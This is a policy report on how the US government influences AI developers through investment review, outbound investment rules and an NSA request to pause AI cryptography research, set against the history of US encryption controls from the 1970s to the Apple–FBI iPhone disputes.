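The clearest report of CFIUS forcing an investor out of an AI company concerns Rain AI, a California startup that designed chips modeled on the brain and was backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in Rain AI's $25 million funding round in 2022. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported on November 30 that CFIUS had told the fund to unwind the investment.

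Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, but Firstpost cited supporting evidence from the data company PitchBook, which recorded that Prosperity7 had sold its stake to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. CFIUS would not discuss the case, and Altman, Rain AI and both investors declined to comment. Bloomberg's report appeared a month after Biden's AI order, but CFIUS had given the instruction during the previous year, possibly before the order. A developer therefore had little reason to see the order and the instruction as parts of one campaign.

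In March 2024, Anthropic chose to exclude Saudi buyers from the sale of an 8% stake in the company held by FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. FTX had bought the stake for $500 million, and it was by then worth more than $1 billion. One source told CNBC that Anthropic's executives had cited national security. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* (2024) repeats this account, and neither outlet mentions a request from CFIUS. CFIUS would probably have had no power over the sale if a buyer had received only shares, without a board seat or technical information.

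Anthropic's executives excluded the Saudis but did not object to all Gulf investors. The largest buyer in the first part of the sale was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The executives may have had the Rain AI case in mind, or they may have been acting on their own view of Saudi Arabia.

Microsoft's deal with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, involved a different kind of government pressure. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. CFIUS had no authority over the investment, because the money was leaving the United States. The outbound rules were not yet in force and have never covered the UAE.

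Even so, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. According to press reports, Biden administration officials pressed G42 for months to cut its ties with China, including its use of Huawei equipment. The officials' main leverage was over exports, since G42 needed licenses to get the advanced American chips it wanted.

Gulf funds have since invested in the three best-known American startups in frontier AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Mubadala and G42 founded, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and xAI's $6 billion round that December. Qatar's sovereign fund also invested in xAI that month and joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX then helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026.

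None of these investments is among the 11 that presidents have blocked. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it may have reviewed some of them or imposed conditions privately, but no public evidence shows that it did.

The Trump administration has generally welcomed such money. In February 2026, the Treasury Department asked for ideas on a faster process for foreign investors it already knows, according to PolicyRisk's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* suggests that the UAE has received favorable treatment in return for investment. It alleges that people and companies tied to the UAE put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before Trump's inauguration, and that his administration has since taken at least ten actions that benefit the country.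 The document is partisan, and the order of events does not prove an exchange of favors. A later administration could change the current policy without a new law.

### How much CFIUS could extract from a developer

CFIUS cannot stop a training run or block the release of a model, and it has no power over a developer that raises all its money from Americans. Its leverage over other developers depends on how much they need a particular foreign investor.

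Suppose the Gulf fund in the earlier example insists on a board seat and CFIUS objects. The developer loses the full $9 billion only if nobody else will buy its shares. If American investors would buy them at a valuation 5% lower, the developer has to sell about 3.16% of the company to raise the same amount. The extra shares are worth about $470 million at the original valuation. The government could not extract a concession that cost the developer more than this by threatening the deal alone. A developer that was short of cash and had few other bidders would be in a much weaker position.

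The government could gain more control over a company by attaching conditions to a deal than by blocking it. Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. Trump reopened the review and allowed the purchase under a national security agreement. The agreement gives the government a permanent "golden share", which lets it veto certain company decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

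Officials could ask for a similar golden share if a foreign investor sought a large stake in an AI developer. The law limits conditions to risks that arise from the deal itself, so a demand to let the military use a model without restrictions would be hard to justify. The developer could also walk away from the investment. But courts have little power to overrule the government's assessment of the risk, and the golden share suggests that this administration is willing to ask for a lot. The developer's best protection is to sell foreigners only small, passive stakes, which CFIUS cannot review.

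### The CFIUS provisions of H.R. 7688

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, H.R. 7688, would change little for AI companies that seek foreign money. Its CFIUS provisions mostly concern farmland. If the Secretary of Agriculture flagged certain land purchases by investors from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, the committee would have to decide whether to review them. The secretary would also join the committee for cases involving agriculture. Section 721 would become section 316 and remain exempt from the Act's expiration date.

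The same bill would make much larger changes to section 705, the information-gathering power behind the reporting mandate. It would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion," so the president could demand only "necessary" information. A president who revived the mandate would then have a harder time defending broad questions about AI safety. But the bill would also raise the maximum fine for failing to comply from $10,000 to $100,000.

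The bill would also send every civil lawsuit against an action under the Act to the D.C. Circuit. A developer challenging a Title I order could not start before a trial judge, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. It would have to start in the D.C. Circuit, which has been more deferential to the Pentagon.

In June 2026, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding the bill's text to the annual defense bill, which Congress often uses to renew the Act.

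### Limits on American money abroad

In August 2023, eleven weeks before his AI order, Biden used his emergency economic powers to direct the Treasury Department to restrict some American investment in Chinese technology. The rules took effect on January 2, 2025, and cover semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. They ban some investments and require Americans to report others. Treasury does not review deals one by one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains, so investors must determine for themselves which rule applies.

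For AI, the answer depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computation was used to train it. The table compares the current limits, as listed in the law firm Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, with those Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
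| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| AI trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^24 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Other AI trained with more than 10^23 operations, or intended for hacking tools or controlling robots | Report to Treasury | Banned |
| Smaller AI systems for ordinary civilian use | No duty | Banned |

The ban on investing in Chinese models generally starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting mandate's threshold of 10^26. For biological models, the ban starts at 10^24 operations, ten times the 10^23 at which American developers would have had to report a model.

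An important Chinese model, DeepSeek's V3, fell below even the lower general limit. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. If DeepSeek had been selling shares, an American fund could have bought some and would only have had to notify Treasury, provided the model was not intended for military, intelligence or surveillance work.

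The rules also leave out many ordinary financial investments. Americans can buy publicly traded Chinese shares, for example, or put up to $2 million into certain investment funds as passive partners. The U.S. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban

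On December 18, 2025, Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, in a new Title VIII of the DPA. Title VIII has its own seven-year limit and does not expire with the Act's temporary titles. The statute added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also extended the rules to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. However, the law firm Wiley does not list Venezuela among the countries in Treasury's proposal (*Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, 2026).

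Congress authorized $150 million a year for the program in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*. The office had been receiving only about five notifications a month, so the size of the authorization suggests that lawmakers expected much more enforcement.

Treasury's proposal, published on October 22, 2026, would ban investment in any company in the covered countries that develops an AI system, however small. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too quickly for a single number to identify advanced models. The proposal defines AI broadly enough to include the software in drones, robots and self-driving cars.

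The proposal would also make it harder for companies to escape the ban by moving abroad. After Manus, an AI startup founded in China, moved to Singapore, Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in it. The new test would cover a company, wherever it had its official headquarters, if a Chinese person or institution could direct its management or if its main business activities were in China.

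The new rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Public comments close on December 7, and the statute requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Until then, the thresholds remain in force.

### What the outbound rules mean for an American developer

The outbound rules affect an American developer mainly if it wants to buy a Chinese AI company, form a joint venture with one or open a new laboratory in China. They do not restrict what the developer trains at home, which models it releases or whom it accepts money from. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of China, so they have little to lose. Microsoft has more to lose because it has long had a research laboratory in Beijing, although the current rules exempt some dealings between a parent company and its existing foreign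 subsidiaries.

A parent company can be liable for investments its foreign subsidiaries make. The first penalty under Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program went to Amidi, an American company linked to the startup investor Plug and Play. In April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a robotics and AI company in Shanghai, and Amidi did not report it. Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the amount invested, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 but did not announce it until October (Simpson Thacher, *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, 2026). A frontier developer could easily pay such a fine, but it would have to track the investments of every foreign company it controls.

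The rules also affect developers through their investors. A venture capital firm with stakes in both American and Chinese AI has to check its Chinese deals against the rules, and under the proposal it would have to stop most new ones. This could help American developers, because some of the money that would have gone to Chinese rivals may go to them instead.

For that reason, the outbound rules are weak evidence that Washington wants to control its own AI industry. Even a government that left American developers alone would have good reason to deny money to their Chinese competitors. Trump's choices support this interpretation. He canceled Biden's order requiring American developers to report but kept Biden's investment restrictions, which his Treasury Department now proposes to make much stricter.

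## Government attempts to control encryption since the 1970s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, most American experts on it worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then university researchers and private companies began inventing strong codes. Over the next four decades, officials tried to restrict this work with secrecy orders, export rules, government purchases and court orders. The encryption sector has a longer record of resisting such pressure than any other American technology sector.

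### Warnings and secrecy orders

The NSA first tried to control research funding. In June 1975, a researcher who worked with the agency told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, that only the NSA could legally pay for cryptography research. The NSF's lawyers found no such law, and the NSA's legal office knew of none, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Two NSA officials visited the NSF in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control. Fred Weingarten, who ran the grant program, told them he had already checked and there was no such directive. He agreed to send them grant proposals for comment but refused to accept secret objections.

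A few months later, the pressure shifted to publication. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers at which researchers planned to present several important papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the institute that publishing such work might violate arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his students' papers himself to spare the students the legal risk. The government prosecuted nobody.

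The government's own lawyers thought this threat was weak. In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the White House science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought a requirement to submit papers for review before publication might be lawful if it came with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The opinion remained unpublished until a congressional hearing in 1980, so researchers who received warnings before then could not know how doubtful the government's case was. At the hearing, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said that he disagreed with the opinion and that it did not bind his agency.

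In April 1978, the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets defense agencies obtain secrecy orders on private patent applications. One order went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented a device for encrypting data. Davida and his university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months.

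The NSA may not have been entitled to that order. A discussion under *Newly unclassified NSA document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes what appears to be Davida's patent, which gives the government rights in the invention because NSF grants helped pay for it. The House committee argued that when an agency has such an interest, only that agency may request secrecy.

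The other order covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed for ordinary telephones and radios. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in the same discussion, the agency's research and communications security staff opposed an order, and one senior official pointed out that the device used well-known techniques. The operations staff, who intercepted foreign messages, wanted secrecy. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The inventors took their case to the press, and the government withdrew the order that October.

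In both cases the NSA was backed by a valid statute and criminal penalties, but it still gave way within months. It would have had trouble defending secrecy for techniques that were already public, and each order drew more attention to the invention. By 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, the newest from 1967.

### Inman's voluntary review

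Inman then tried persuasion, giving a public speech in January 1979, a rare step for an NSA director. He warned that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages and could expose American ones. He wanted a law to restrict publication of a small core of sensitive work. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group to look for a compromise.

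The dispute over grants resumed in August 1980, when the NSF declined to fund part of a proposal by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, because the NSA wanted to pay for it instead. Adleman objected because he did not know what conditions would come with the NSA's money. After newspapers reported the story, the two agencies agreed that both could fund such work. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* compares the moment to the arrival of government controls in physics, with the atomic bomb, and in biology, with the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA.

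The study group rejected compulsory review in 1981. It recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, but authors would be free to refuse and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research.

The NSA could see some papers before publication and raise objections, but Inman did not get the law he wanted. The arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

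### Encryption as a munition

Export controls affected companies far more than the review did. The State Department's munitions list regulated cryptographic devices and speech scramblers alongside weapons, and companies needed a license to sell them abroad. At first this mattered to few firms. According to the House committee, American exports of such devices were worth $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979. By the early 1990s, though, software companies wanted to build encryption into products they sold worldwide.

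Under a 1992 agreement with the industry, companies could get quick approval to export software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as long to break, and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10^26 times as long. In August 1995, the French student Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using computers he borrowed at work and at universities.

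Some companies bargained with the government. Lotus, which had a large business to protect, gave way at least in part. In 1996, it provided foreign customers of its Notes software with a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them. The agency then had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, an antinuclear activist and programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill introduced by Joe Biden said that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages. A friend put PGP on American computer networks, and within days people abroad had copies.

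Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for possibly exporting a munition without a license. He raised a legal defense fund and became famous. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad and scan into a computer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The investigation was costly and frightening for Zimmermann, but even a conviction could not have removed PGP from thousands of foreign computers.

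### The Clipper chip and its flaw

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise that would give Americans strong encryption but let investigators decrypt their communications. It centered on the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls using a secret NSA algorithm with 80-bit keys. The administration planned to make Clipper a standard by buying it for federal agencies and allowing its export, without banning competing products. AT&T had been about to sell a phone with ordinary encryption but switched to Clipper after the government promised to buy the new model.

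The system relied on key escrow, meaning the government kept a copy of each chip's key. The factory gave every chip a serial number and a permanent secret key. It split a copy of that key into two parts, one for the Treasury Department and one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and neither part alone revealed anything about the key.

For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key. The chip then sent a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

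80 bits (the session key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key) + 32 bits (the serial number) + 16 bits (a checksum) = 128 bits

The chip encrypted this whole field with another key that all Clipper chips shared. Investigators with a warrant could read the serial number with the shared key, then obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the session key and listen to the call.

To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip refused to work unless the checksum was correct. But it did not know the sender's permanent key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key was real. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, realized that a cheat could try random fields until one passed. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze tested a related government device that took about 38 milliseconds per try:

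65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes on average

The other chip accepted the resulting field, but investigators could not use it. A 42-minute wait was impractical for a phone call but bearable for a stored file or an email. Someone who cheated this way would have the NSA's strong encryption without the government having a copy of the key.

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the administration, but the program was already in trouble. Foreign customers did not want phones that the US government could tap, and Americans could get other encryption for free. Few people outside government bought Clipper phones, and the administration abandoned the chip. The prospect of a government contract had persuaded AT&T to use the chip, but government purchasing could not create demand among other buyers.

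### Code as speech

In the 1990s, a graduate student and a law professor challenged the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed 2–1 in May 1999.

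That ruling did not become a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case eventually ended without a final decision on the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his course website. The trial court ruled against him, reasoning that such code mostly does a job and only occasionally expresses ideas. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and a court may still let the government restrict protected speech for a strong enough reason. The ruling gives an AI developer an argument for publishing its training code, but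 it offers much less protection for selling answers from a model whose code and weights stay secret.

By then, the government had mostly retreated. In late 1996, President Bill Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems for recovering keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that 56-bit keys were no longer secure by breaking one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed the export of most mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

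Companies had argued for years that the rules handed sales to foreign competitors. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. This commercial argument probably mattered more than the lawsuits, since the government began loosening the rules before any appeals court had ruled against it. Still, the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade.

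### The attempts to unlock iPhones

In 2014, Apple redesigned its iPhone software so that the company could no longer extract data from a locked phone. In October 2015, federal prosecutors asked a court in Brooklyn to order Apple to bypass the lock on a drug dealer's older phone, which the company could still do. They relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple had complied with many such orders, but when Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked for its views, it objected. Orenstein ruled for Apple on February 29, 2016, finding that prosecutors wanted a power Congress had declined to give them.

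The better-known case began two weeks before that ruling. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone 5C used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. A court ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let a computer enter guesses. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in roughly 13 minutes.

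Apple refused publicly. It estimated that up to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, but its main objection was that governments would demand the same tool again. It also argued that an order to write code was compelled speech. On March 21, the day before the hearing, prosecutors asked for a delay, and a week later they withdrew the request because an outside firm had unlocked the phone. Prosecutors in Brooklyn dropped their appeal after someone supplied the passcode.

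The government withdrew its demands in court but got into both phones. Apple and the FBI both avoided the risk of an unfavorable binding ruling. The San Bernardino order closely resembles a demand that an AI developer retrain a model, because it required Apple's own engineers to build something the company did not want to exist.

### Where compulsion worked

Officials had much more success when they asked a company for data or access it already had and could point to a clear statute. In late 2007, the government used the Protect America Act, which Congress had passed that August, to order Yahoo to hand over the communications of certain foreign targets without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

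The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. When the company still held out, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. The first week would have cost $1.75 million, and the total after n weeks would have been:

$1.75 million × (2^n − 1)

Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and almost $7.2 billion after twelve, more than its 2007 revenue. It began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

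Secrecy strengthened the government's position. Yahoo could not write an open letter to its customers, as Apple did eight years later, and its rivals could not see that it was resisting. Yahoo's identity as the company in the case remained secret until 2013, and the threatened fine remained secret until 2014. According to leaked NSA slides, Google and Facebook joined the same surveillance program in 2009, after Yahoo's defeat gave the government a favorable precedent.

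The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order could tap calls, and Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for the work. The companies argued about cost and missed deadlines, but they built the equipment. The law did not require them to decrypt messages when only the customer had the key.

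In 2013, the case of Lavabit, a much smaller target, showed the limits of this approach. Ladar Levison ran the encrypted email service, whose customers included Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the NSA's secrets. When a judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, Levison gave the FBI his encryption key but then closed the company.

The Yahoo case also shows the risk of generalizing from the famous encryption disputes. The public learned of Davida, Zimmermann and Apple partly because they resisted openly. Companies that obeyed quietly would have left little trace, so the known cases probably make coercion look less effective than it was.

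### The NSA's request of 2026

In 2026, the NSA faced a new version of its old problem because AI models had become good at breaking codes. At first, companies published this work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, one that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

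Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies thought they might succeed with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work.

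VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them agreed, but Reuters' two sources say they did (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One source says Anthropic has been holding off since October, and both say Google's research practically stopped in November.

The companies gave a more guarded account in a joint statement on December 5. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that slowing legitimate research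 will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing. He said on a podcast that the government had rightly taken for itself the power to decide "who sees what when" in such work. He also called encryption a special case, so his remark is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept the same control over other research.

The request resembles Inman's review in that the NSA relied on cooperation where its legal power was doubtful, but the request is much larger.

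| | Voluntary review from 1981 | Request of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA wanted | A look at papers before publication | A pause in the research itself |
| Whom it had to persuade | Researchers across the country | Three known companies |
| How it made its case | Speeches, hearings and a public study group | Private talks that stayed secret for months |
| What a refusal might bring | Criticism, and perhaps a new law | Possible export controls on a company's main products |

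The last difference matters especially for Anthropic, which received the NSA's request knowing that the Commerce Department had reserved the right to restore its June export controls on the company's models. A professor who ignored the NSA in 1981 risked far less.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic agreed out of fear. Cryptographers often withhold details of a serious flaw until people can protect themselves, and the company's July papers concerned systems that nobody relied on. Anthropic might have kept the later findings secret without being asked. The pause is better evidence of pressure, because the joint statement argues for continuing such research and one of Reuters' sources says that Anthropic has lost nearly two months.

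According to Geo News, the NSA has sent the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and is considering asking for the right to see important findings first. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

A government right to review findings before publication would be easier to defend in court, since the Justice Department thought in 1978 that such review might be constitutional with proper safeguards. A rule requiring security clearances would shut out many of the companies' foreign researchers, and the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science it did not fund. VandeHei, who praises the NSA's work with the companies as proactive, also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He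 compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

### Is frontier AI like encryption?

Controls on encryption failed largely because the technology was easy to copy and many people could make it. Zimmermann wrote PGP on a personal computer, and it fit on a floppy disk. To keep strong encryption from spreading, officials would have had to stop every capable programmer in the world, including those in countries that wanted to sell encryption products.

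Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. Only a few companies can do it, and they need huge data centers full of advanced chips. Officials can find such a site, identify its owner and threaten its power supply, chip deliveries or sales. In this respect, a frontier developer is closer to Yahoo or a telephone company than to Zimmermann. It also has investors and large contracts, so it cannot easily close in protest the way Levison closed Lavabit.

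AI models resemble encryption again once a developer publishes their weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The June order could remove Claude Fable 5 from the market because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published them, no order could have recalled the copies from strangers' computers. Chinese companies already publish strong models, so Washington's control over American developers does not give it control over the technology.

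AI developers also have weaker allies than encryption companies had. In the 1990s, software firms, civil liberties groups and many customers all wanted strong encryption without government keys. AI companies disagree about how much government control they want, and some of their leaders have asked for more. Much of the public also wants AI development to slow down. If the government pressed one developer, competitors might be willing to cooperate, as the Pentagon found when it broke with Anthropic.

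A control can have large effects even if it eventually fails. The export rules held back strong encryption for years. A delay that long would matter a great deal in AI, where a model can fall behind in months, and it would hurt the United States if its rivals kept working. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to code-breaking and Chinese researchers continued at full speed, a two-month American pause would close about two thirds of it.

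The research that the NSA wants to restrict combines features of both technologies. Finding a new weakness may take a frontier model and a great deal of computing power, which few companies have, but the result is mathematics that anyone who learns it can write down in a few pages. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same work: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But the NSA only needs the secret to last until banks, governments and websites have replaced the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own before the first half of 2027.

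## What AI developers said and did between 2023 and 2025

Unlike the companies that fought encryption controls, the AI developers covered by the reporting mandate left behind almost no lawsuits, open letters or legal defense funds. They answered the government's survey, their trade groups asked for fewer reports, and by July 2025 four of them had Pentagon contracts. They may have cooperated because they expected state control, or for reasons unrelated to the mandate.

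### What would count as evidence

A developer that saw the mandate as the start of a takeover would probably have shown it. Its executives might have said so at the time, or its lobbyists might have tried to limit what the government could do next. It might have fought the survey in court, as Apple fought the FBI. It might also have changed its conduct soon after October 2023, for example by courting the military in the hope of better treatment. If fear of the mandate caused such a change, the change should have partly reversed after Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

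A statement from 2023 or 2024 is better evidence than a recollection from 2025, because the speaker did not yet know who would win the election or which version of events would be useful. Developers' statements are also better evidence than investors', since developers had to do the reporting. But developers had a reason to be polite in public, because the department that sent the survey also controls their exports.

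### A mostly friendly reception

The companies knew that Biden had used the Defense Production Act. A week after the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless welcomed the order as a critical step forward in governing AI. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he was confident that the company's existing practices would fit the order's principles.

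OpenAI had already asked for much more government control than the order imposed. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its rules. Such an agency would have decided who could develop a model, which the mandate did not do. A reporting requirement is therefore unlikely to have alarmed Altman, though his critics suspected he wanted rules too expensive for smaller rivals.

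Most of the open resistance came from elsewhere in the industry. In November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, organized a letter to Biden. Its signatories complained that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model could impose heavy reporting duties on small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

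Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that IBM and Meta led a lobbying campaign in Congress against rules for frontier models, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by frontier models, told Politico that he would need to know what the threat was before he could legislate. Meta, the leading frontier developer in the campaign, published its models' weights, so a licensing law would have disrupted its business more than OpenAI's. Companies routinely lobby against costly rules, so the campaign does not show that these companies expected the government to take them over.

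### The survey and an official's promise

No company publicly refused to answer the January 2024 survey, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced no penalties. According to a law firm's summary on the legal news site Mondaq, BIS expected the companies that had completed the survey to file quarterly reports under its proposed rule. The companies' compliance is weak evidence about how they viewed the government's power, because answering was so little burden that they would have done it whether or not they were afraid.

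Developers had more reason to worry about a White House official's remarks than about the survey. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar." The mandate did not require systems to meet a safety standard before release, but a developer who took Buchanan literally could have expected the government to start approving releases.

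In the same interview, Buchanan demanded safety from developers and promised restraint, saying that officials were not trying to "upend the apple cart" and only wanted regulators to be ready for AI.

### What the trade groups asked BIS to change

BIS's proposed quarterly rule gave companies a formal chance to object. The fullest response among the main trade groups' filings came in CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, began by saying that it appreciated BIS's efforts to ensure that powerful models were safe and reliable. It then asked BIS to

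- require reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter
- give companies 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30
- let a company with nothing new to report simply confirm that it was still operating a model or cluster
- provide a safer way to submit answers than email
- exempt the reports explicitly from public records requests
- develop the questionnaire in open consultation with the industry.

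CCIA also wanted a consistent way to count the training operations that developers would have to report. It recommended a method from the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in 2023.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. The members it surveyed thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year for each company, or about 83 hours a report, was too low. A company would need help from the people who run its data centers, build its models, test them, forecast customers' demand and handle its legal affairs. The Chamber also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already described.

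The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, also filed comments. The Center warned that centralized reporting could discourage people from contributing to open-source AI and slow its development.

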